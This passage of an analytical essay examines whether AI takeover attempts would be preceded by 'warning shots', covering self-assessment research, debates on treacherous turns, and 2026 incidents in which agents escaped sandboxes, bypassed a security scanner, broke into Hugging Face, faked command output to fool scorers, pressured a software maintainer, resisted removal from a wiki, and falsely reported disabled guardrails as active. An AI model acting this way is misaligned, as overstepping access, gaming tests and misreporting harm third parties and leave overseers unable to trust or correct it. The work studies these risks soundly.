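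Current models make larger errors than this, mostly by overestimating their chances of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. A risk-neutral model should accept a job whenever it thinks its chance of success is above 50%. The models' choices fit a rule like this, given their own estimates and some dislike of risk. But every model overestimated its chances, and kept doing so even after failing about half the time. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

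Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models to judge finished attempts at 100 harder programming tasks. Gemini 3 Pro predicted success 77% of the time when the true rate was 22%. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% against a true rate of 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. Even with an average overestimate of 20 points, much less than any of these, the AI in the example with a true chance of 40% would put its chance above 60% half the time.

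These results give some reason to expect clumsy early attempts from any current model that sought power. But a takeover is very different from a coding job, and a system nearly capable of one would probably be better at predicting its own success. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly.

### Many systems with the same blind spot

The number of systems also matters. If ten systems each have a 9% chance of acting too early and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 62%. If the ten are identical copies that always make the same mistake, that chance is still 9%. The table adds two cases in between, for ten systems with the same true chance, threshold and spread of errors as before.

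| How closely the ten systems' errors agree | Chance that at least one acts too early |
|---|---|
| **Independent** | 62% |
| **Correlation of 0.2** | 51% |
| **Correlation of 0.77** | 26% |
| **Identical** | 9% |

The two middle correlations come from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Although different companies made the models, the models tended to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction. Kaddour and colleagues found something similar when models predicted whether a coding task would succeed. All three models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

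Models seem to make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even when their makers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend, and harder questions did not explain much of it. A world with many AI companies may therefore get fewer early warnings than we would expect from the number of companies.

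Even exact copies of an AI wouldn't share every error, because each works with different information and instructions. But when copies share a mistake, they may all act on it at the same time. Ten simultaneous attempts to gain power would be easy to notice, but they would also be harder to survive than one.

### Hubinger, Shah and Kokotajlo

AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger, Rohin Shah and Daniel Kokotajlo debated this in 2020, in Hubinger's post *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* and the discussion below it. Hubinger expected advanced AI systems to be much alike. Training one costs far more than running copies of it, so most organisations would use copies of the first successful system, and rivals would imitate its methods to avoid an expensive failure. The systems would then either all be aligned or all be misaligned.

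From this he concluded that people were unlikely to get a warning about deceptive AI. He thought a warning would most likely come from a deceptive system that acted despite doubting it would succeed, because a system with different goals might otherwise act first or replace it. Systems that share the same goals don't face that risk, so they can all wait for the best moment and then act together in a way that people can't reverse.

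Shah disagreed at almost every step. He expected systems to share algorithms but not the data that companies use to adapt them to particular jobs, and he thought alignment depended a good deal on that data. He also pointed out that people are built very much alike and still often fail to coordinate. He then listed five ways a warning could arrive:

- An AI too incompetent to have real aims does something that shows what a more capable one would do.
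- A misaligned AI tries to deceive people and bungles it.
- A competent one is about to be replaced and tries a plan that it knows will probably fail.
- Researchers demonstrate convincingly that a system is misaligned.
- Another AI demonstrates it.

He thought similarity between systems made only the last of these less likely. If people got no warnings at all, he thought the likely reason would be a sudden jump in what AI systems could do together. Hubinger replied that similarity also made bungled and desperate attempts less likely. He would not count a laboratory discovery as the same sort of warning, because studying a reactor meltdown in a laboratory is different from living through Chernobyl.

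Kokotajlo defended Hubinger's conclusion without assuming any jump. He distinguished the ability to take over the world from the abilities to deceive and to know whether one can take over. All three could improve gradually. If the ability to take over comes last, AI systems will already be good enough at deception and self-assessment to hold back until they are likely to win, so their first attempt will probably succeed. He compared this to a mutiny, where the captain sees no small mutinies beforehand because the sailors keep quiet until enough of them have joined.

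Kokotajlo's argument requires models to become good at self-assessment before they are able to take over. The results on overconfidence show that models so far assess themselves badly, which gives Shah some support, but only while this remains true.

#### Weak and strong warning shots

Part of the disagreement was over what counts as a *warning shot*, meaning a failure small enough to survive and clear enough to change what people do. Kokotajlo at first required deaths or losses in the millions, because he thought a warning had to persuade people who had ignored the existing evidence. Shah counted a failure if it could create agreement among experts, even if researchers caught it during training. Hubinger required a deployed system to cause obvious real-world harm, and by default he expected no such warning about deception.

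Kokotajlo then distinguished *strong* warning shots, in which an AI tries to take over and fails, from *weak* ones, which are anything less serious. Shah's rough estimates were a 95% chance of a deception that does minor damage, such as an assistant pretending not to know how to use a scheduling tool, and 90% for something comparable to a crime, such as embezzling a company's money. He gave 60% for major damage and 20% for a failed takeover. He assumed that progress has no sudden jumps and that nobody has solved the problem before AI systems can do the harm in question.

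Shah agreed that a strong warning shot might well never come, but he didn't think this mattered much, because he expected weak ones to make people considerably more careful. Kokotajlo expected them to produce only a moderate increase in caution. By the end, they disagreed more about how people would respond than about how AI systems would behave.

Shah's best argument was that people deceive each other constantly without waiting until they can take over the world, so we should expect AI systems to do the same. This seems right for a system with modest aims, such as completing a task or moving some money. It is less convincing for a system with a single enormous aim, which would risk that aim every time it told a small lie. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect weak warnings from AI systems in general than from the systems that would eventually attempt a takeover.

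### Whether weaker systems would act too soon

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the most pessimistic position. In *Will there be warning shots?*, written to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They argue that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last second. They also do not expect harm to increase in step with ability, since primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon.

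They accept that weaker AI might cause a disaster first, but they think people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping make a biological weapon, a company might say that the AI had been too stupid to notice the trick and that the solution was a smarter AI.

Their claim about superintelligence is close to true by definition, since they are describing a system that doesn't make that sort of mistake. The claim doesn't settle what less capable systems would do before then, which might have strong reasons to hurry.

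*A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* describes a newly trained model that has goals and understands its situation but is too weak to be confident that a takeover would succeed. Its developers are about to train it further, which may change its goals. Competitors are also training models, and one may already have a more capable system. If the model waits, it may never get another chance. In terms of the threshold, cooperation is therefore worth very little to it, and even an attempt that will probably fail could be its best option.

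The same post says that such a model would lie low instead if it expected a later AI to escape human control and create a world the model would partly like. It could leave the attempt to that AI, since an early attempt would only alarm people and make them more careful. This resembles Hubinger's argument about similar systems, but it requires only that the later system's goals overlap with the model's own. The post also points out that slowing development might have a drawback, because each model would have more time to plan before a rival appeared.

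A model's abilities are also uneven. It might be outstanding at finding software flaws but poor at predicting how a bank or an army would respond to an attack. The first system with any real chance of taking over might have gaps like this, which would likely lead to a plan that works for a while and then fails visibly. Even if such a system had to be fairly rational in general, it could still judge badly whether to wait, because most training tasks don't require that skill.

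Instead of attacking or waiting, a weak system could ask for what it wants or urge its developers to stop training its successor. That would give people some warning, though they might not believe it.

Given these replies, early failures from power-seeking systems are fairly likely if developers keep replacing their models quickly and the models still judge their own chances of success poorly. Both conditions could change. A developer that promised to preserve its models and their goals would give them less reason to attempt a takeover in desperation, but it would also give a patient model more time.

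### What a patient system would do in the tests

Suppose some unneeded access is worth 0.5 to an AI, and taking it carries a 1% chance that somebody will notice and retrain the AI. If the AI values its future at 60, the expected loss is 0.6, so it leaves the access alone. If it cares only about the present task, which it values at 5, the expected loss is 0.05, so it takes the access. The system with the greatest long-term ambitions therefore has the most reason to behave well in small matters.

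Tests for precursors mainly catch systems that are impatient, short-sighted or unaware that they are being tested. Such systems can do serious damage, so finding them is worthwhile. But a developer that removed them all could still be left with a patient system.

The three precursors would not all disappear together. A patient schemer would avoid taking unauthorised access, because a log might record it. It could still become hard to replace through permitted, useful work. It would also have good reason to hide its most dangerous abilities if it thought it could do so convincingly. Barkan and colleagues note that this is difficult for an overconfident model. To hit a chosen low score, the model must know which questions it would have got right. If it overestimates itself, it will score well below its target, perhaps by enough for testers to notice.

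If a safe system and a treacherous one would both behave well, it can seem that no evidence could reassure anyone. The legal scholar John Danaher raises this objection to Bostrom's reasoning, which he compares to *sceptical theism*. Sceptical theists hold that terrible suffering doesn't count against the existence of a good God, because people can't expect to understand God's reasons for allowing it. In the same way, a believer in the treacherous turn can explain away any amount of good conduct.

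The objection is a strong one against anyone who treats a treacherous turn as certain. But good conduct is still some evidence that a system is trustworthy, as long as a treacherous one might slip, as in the earlier example of 100 clean runs. When repeating the same tests no longer helps, further reassurance has to come from other evidence, such as the model's internal activity or how its developers trained it.

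Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes systems that these tests should catch. It uses the term *fitness-seeking* for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation, such as wanting a high reward for the current task. Such a system gains nothing by waiting, because its only opportunity is the current task, and it often doesn't care whether people find out afterwards. Its copies are also unlikely to conspire, because one would readily report another to earn a reward. Hubinger's argument that similar systems will act together therefore doesn't apply to them, at least at first.

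Redwood Research doesn't think this makes these systems safe. The systems' motives could change while they are in use, for example if one copy took up an ambitious goal and passed it on to others through a shared memory. A test before release might then find only short-sighted misconduct in a system that later became patient. And even a system that wanted only a high reward might, if it were capable enough, decide that seizing control was the most reliable way to get it.

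Developers would probably notice misconduct from fitness-seeking systems long before a large failure. Redwood Research worries that this misconduct might never look incriminating enough to make anyone stop building more capable models. When a model cheats on a coding test or overstates its results, its developer sees a fault to correct, usually one with an ordinary explanation. The developer might correct hundreds of these faults, know quite well that its models' motives were not what it intended, and still carry on.

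## The small failures of 2026 and how people responded

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems, tried to trick a real programmer into accepting malicious code, and filled an abandoned website with messages to one another. OpenAI called one of these events a "warning shot". People use that phrase loosely, and two plainer terms help clarify what it means.

An *incident* is an event in which an agent exceeds its limits and something real is at stake. A *near miss* is an incident that could easily have done serious harm but did not, through luck or intervention. Both terms describe what happened, but whether an incident was also a warning shot depends on what people did afterwards, so nobody can tell on the day.

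### METR's estimate before the summer

A few months earlier, the non-profit METR had estimated how far misbehaving agents could get inside an AI company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let its researchers study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored agents. METR considered whether those agents had the motive, means and opportunity for a *rogue deployment*, in which agents work on their own without anyone's approval or knowledge.

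METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it robust. They could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. The agents did well at engineering work that is easy to check, but much worse at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting what an opponent would do.

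METR drew its evidence on motive mostly from real incidents and from cheating in its own tests, and put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misalignment. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. On this evidence, an agent might start a rogue deployment because it helped with a task, though people worry most about agents that want long-term power.

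To test how much opportunity a misbehaving model would have, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as one. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But if Anthropic had also monitored the researcher's notes, as it can monitor a model's reasoning, it would have noticed the misbehavior almost at once. Safety therefore depended heavily on models continuing to plan in writing that people can read. OpenAI later had trouble reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, which makes this safeguard less reliable.

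METR acknowledges the exercise's limits. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers can't know whether another company did. Companies could remove private details. METR avoided inviting comparisons between them and left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solid nor central, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

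### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI gave limited internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes failures that the company's tests before deployment had missed.

In one case, the model found a better way to train a small language model for a public benchmark. It had been told to post the results only on Slack, the office chat service, but the benchmark's rules called for a public submission on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the benchmark's rules. The conflicting instructions may explain why it tried to post publicly, but not why it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox when the sandbox blocked the submission. Earlier models had given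 up when they were blocked. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but six later record-breaking entries cited it.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security scanner stopped it, the model bypassed the scanner and plainly told its user that it was doing so. Both cases involve access that nobody had granted, and both arose while the model was working on an assigned problem. It had not concealed its aim from the user.

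OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging one action at a time, and can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

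In one of the minor cases, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. In another, it noticed that a resource was missing and began exploring other machines "without a good reason to do so", including colleagues' machines that it failed to enter. This second case is closer than most of these incidents to Turner's idea of a habit of taking access regardless of need, though a confused search for the missing resource would look the same.

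OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. On the day it published this account, its security staff were linking a different set of agents to a break-in at another company.

### The Hugging Face breach

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a known software flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. It had left off most of the safeguards it applies to released models because it wanted to measure what the agents could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

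The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 were impossible. Agents that got stuck discovered that they could leave notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198.

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

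Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They had read the benchmark's published paper and thought an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they devoted much of their work over the next few days to making the cheating look honest. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to a search for solutions. Either way, the attack didn't improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had got its flag.

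The incident caused real damage. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents later also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

#### All three precursors in one case

The case also includes a close match for the auditor example. On 26 June, during an earlier run of the same test, agents gained administrator rights over the package store, and one of them created a permanent user account there. In early July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store, which also erased their notes. On 8 July, agents found another way to leave messages and started again. This is technical persistence, though they apparently wanted the message board to get help with their tests.

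The agents also tried to hide their misconduct, though not their abilities. In at least a fifth of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR studied, they showed clear interest in tampering with the record, and about 7% of the transcripts contain falsified command output. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious trials, but METR warns that it might have missed better ones. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. They were trying to fool the scorer.

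Some agents stopped working on their tasks and gathered credentials and access that might be useful to the group. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the rest. This behavior is hard to explain if each agent was merely trying to finish its own task. Gathering credentials and access fits the prediction of instrumental convergence that agents will collect widely useful resources even without an immediate use for them. But the group's purpose was still to pass the test, and according to METR, the agents were also generally inclined to help their peers.

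The agents often knew they were doing something they weren't allowed to do. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then took another agent's post of "GO" as authorisation and went ahead. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

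#### Signals that nobody acted on

People had several chances to stop this earlier. OpenAI reports that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the package store as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity knocked the store offline. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, although the people leading the response did not yet understand what the message board meant.

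Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and on 21 July the company announced that its agents were involved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

The case also roughly matches the limit METR described in its May estimate. OpenAI had permitted the agents to run but had not permitted their joint project, so the project came close to a rogue deployment. It survived the rebuilding of the system it depended on, and stayed hidden from the people in charge while nobody was looking for it. Once they were looking, OpenAI began stopping the remaining test runs the same day.

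### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

In the following weeks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in its own tests had targeted members of the public. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The published counts imply that Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

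In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on alert people and not on any technical barrier.

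The agent was trying to gain access to other people's systems, and it hid what it was doing from a person, which the Hugging Face agents rarely tried to do. There was also some persistence, as one agent left public messages offering to cooperate and accounts that later agents found and reused. As far as AISI could tell, the agents did all this to solve the exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution, but in others it behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed.

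In August, AISI could not yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. It described the evidence as mixed. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In October, AISI's study *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* returned to why Mythos 5 had made the attack and drew wider lessons about oversight.

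#### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic searched old transcripts and found four incidents of its own. In each, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but an outside partner's faulty set-up had left the connection open. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used a login from one of them to enter a security firm's database.

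Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement after rerunning the Mythos 5 transcript with altered evidence (Anthropic, 2026). Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to conclude that the internet was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

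The case shows that a model's own account of its beliefs can mislead monitors as well as people. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Even so, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

### The wiki incident

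One of the earliest cases did not become public until after the others. On 4 September, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that agents had taken over DseWiki, a German programming site that had received about 20 edits in ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts there, under more than 3,700 names. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

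The agents were taking timed tests that involved looking things up on the web. They used the wiki to pass on answers, predict later questions and share ways around their restrictions. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they also exchanged advice on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents put up backups. The clearest precursors of power-seeking here are unauthorised access and a crude resistance to removal, again to cheat on a test. The harm was slight compared with the Hugging Face case.

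The first post on the unauthorised message board went up on 24 May. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network looked at the site, and the posting stopped the next day. The researchers infer that OpenAI employees had found the activity and shut it down. If so, some people at the company knew its agents were coordinating through the board days before the on-call staff decided that a similar discovery did not justify stopping a run.

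OpenAI did not disclose the episode until Reuters reported it. The company said it had historically treated misalignment as a matter for research papers and system cards, and break-ins as one for security teams. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

### What the agents were after

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to lumping the incidents together. The test conditions were quite different.

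| Case | Internet access | Who or what noticed |
|---|---|---|
| **Long-running model** | Blocked | OpenAI, during limited internal use |
| **Hugging Face** | Blocked | Hugging Face, then an OpenAI security alert |
| **AISI** | Allowed on purpose | General security monitoring, three days after the activity began |
| **Anthropic** | Open by mistake | A search of old transcripts |
| **Wiki** | Part of the task | A moderator of the site |

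In Martin's view, the common failure was that nobody was properly monitoring the tests. The long-running model is an exception, and is the case OpenAI caught before an outside organisation suffered a break-in.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the decisions people made. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told the magazine. This explains a good deal, but not why agents with a fictional target attacked strangers, or why agents that were only looking up facts took over a wiki. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replies that several developers have enormous financial reasons to prevent this behaviour and still can't.

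The investigators mostly agree that the agents exceeded their limits to complete a test or to appear to have completed it. None of the accounts describes an agent that wanted control for its own sake or had plans for its access once the tests no longer mattered. The agents' carelessness also suggests that they had no long-term ambitions, since a system with such ambitions would have had good reason not to crash the package store it depended on or leave thousands of messages on a public website.

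These cases are therefore strong evidence of over-eager work and the short-sighted motives that Redwood Research calls fitness-seeking, but weak evidence of a motive to gain lasting power. They include only behavior that was detected, and a patient system would try to avoid detection. Short-sighted motives also don't limit the harm very much. The agents at Hugging Face gained stolen credentials, an unofficial communications network and administrator access, which would have been just as useful to an agent with worse intentions.

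### Pauses, new tests and disclosure

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely, a remedy similar to the one that worked on the Gemini models in Instrumental Choices.

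OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the company had just spent weeks studying the incident and should be able to recognise it, but the next one may look different.

AISI now requires researchers to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, according to Forkast, and later set conditions for partners that test its unreleased models without safeguards. Anthropic promised in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) to analyse the AISI case as well as its own. It also added tests based on its incidents. When it recreated the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the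 newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Tests built from past failures can't be written until someone has suffered the failure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release remain necessary but can't be the main means of control, and that companies should rely more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. The summer's events support this, since tests before release had not shown OpenAI or Anthropic how their models would behave.

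#### Who has to be told

After the wiki story broke, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misalignment found in training, testing and use, and said the industry had no standard for this. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered these events. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but would not say when.

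Independent investigations depend just as much on the company's goodwill. OpenAI set the dates for METR's inquiry, agreed the questions with METR and could remove non-public information. The inquiry did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to read it, though it says they are often unreliable. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the arrangement to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. Anthropic later offered METR better terms. It gave METR eight weeks, which both sides can extend, provided transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed employees to share confidential information.

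Politicians reacted quickly but had done less by early September. Representative Ted Lieu said AISI's findings made it more urgent to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, which he sponsors with a Republican colleague, before the end of the year. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, it refused to answer. Martin advises against passing a new law after every incident and would start with better monitoring and clearer civil liability.

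In October, Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* that OpenAI agents had disabled safeguards and then told researchers the safeguards were still on. A false report about a safeguard is more worrying than most of the summer's concealment because it misleads the people who would otherwise step in.

### Does a warning shot have to persuade anyone?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that the idea of a warning shot is circular. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone can dismiss it as a minor bug. Sceptics who say they will take a danger seriously after a warning shot are therefore saying only that they will take it seriously after something convinces them.

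Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened its users. It plainly couldn't carry out the threats, so people found them funny, and Microsoft treated the problem as something to patch. Early failures will usually look this incompetent. Gwern compares the reaction to *normalisation of deviance*, in which staff get used to small faults because nothing bad follows. Eventually several faults combine in an accident, and investigators find that there were many earlier warnings.

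Events at OpenAI in early summer fit this description uncomfortably well. Staff saw unauthorised messages in May, apparently found the wiki in June, and traced an alert to the agents' message board a few days later. Each time, they dealt with the fault or decided they could tolerate it, and the tests continued.

The Hugging Face breach did change what OpenAI did, at considerable cost, so in that limited sense it was a warning shot. It was much more serious than the earlier signals, and that alone may explain the response. But it also had a victim outside the company, who had disclosed the breach publicly before OpenAI knew the cause. Developers can far more easily treat a failure as routine when nobody else knows about it, which is a good argument for compulsory disclosure.

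Gwern's objection is right about the word but does not show that warnings are useless. An event can change only some people's minds, and it can be a warning of one danger without being evidence of another. The breach was a clear warning about persistent agents in badly monitored tests. But the agents did not try to take control from people, so someone who accepts that warning can still doubt that AI systems will try to.

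A warning that everyone accepts may still lead to little action. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet preparation for the next pandemic has been modest. To produce restraint, a warning has to come early enough, seem sudden and shocking, and be clearly the work of AI. It must also turn people against risky development instead of persuading them to buy better defences, and someone needs to have a workable policy ready. By these standards, the Hugging Face breach did well on timing and on the role of AI, but few people felt any harm from it, and the remedies were largely better security and monitoring. Those remedies were sensible, but they allow developers to build more capable models as soon as the repairs are finished.

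### Fixing the thresholds in advance

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts decide in advance which signs to look for, called *indicators*. Documented evidence that one has appeared is called an *indication*. The Institute proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The warning level depends on where the signs appear and how serious they are.

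| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| **0** | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| **1** | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| **2** | Isolated cases in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| **3** | Several cases in real use with a consistent pattern |
| **4** | Widespread cases in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
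| **5** | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is on a large scale |

The Hugging Face breach shows how hard such a scale is to apply. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But it harmed a real company and involved deception, unauthorised resources and agents working together to circumvent human control, all of which belong at level 4. The scale treats behaviour in tests as less serious than behaviour in ordinary use. In 2026, however, some of the worst behaviour occurred in tests, because testers had removed the safeguards and the agents still reached the outside world.

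The Institute had also already found evidence of all seven indicators, some of it from real use. Indicators that are already partly met can still show that things are getting worse, but only if the steps between levels are clear. Reaching a level does not by itself commit anyone to act, and the Institute left concrete measures to later publications.

A threshold is more useful when it specifies the response as well as the event that triggers it. OpenAI adopted a small rule like this after the breach. Responders to the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was real, so the rule would have stopped that run if someone had classed a message board for agents as severe.
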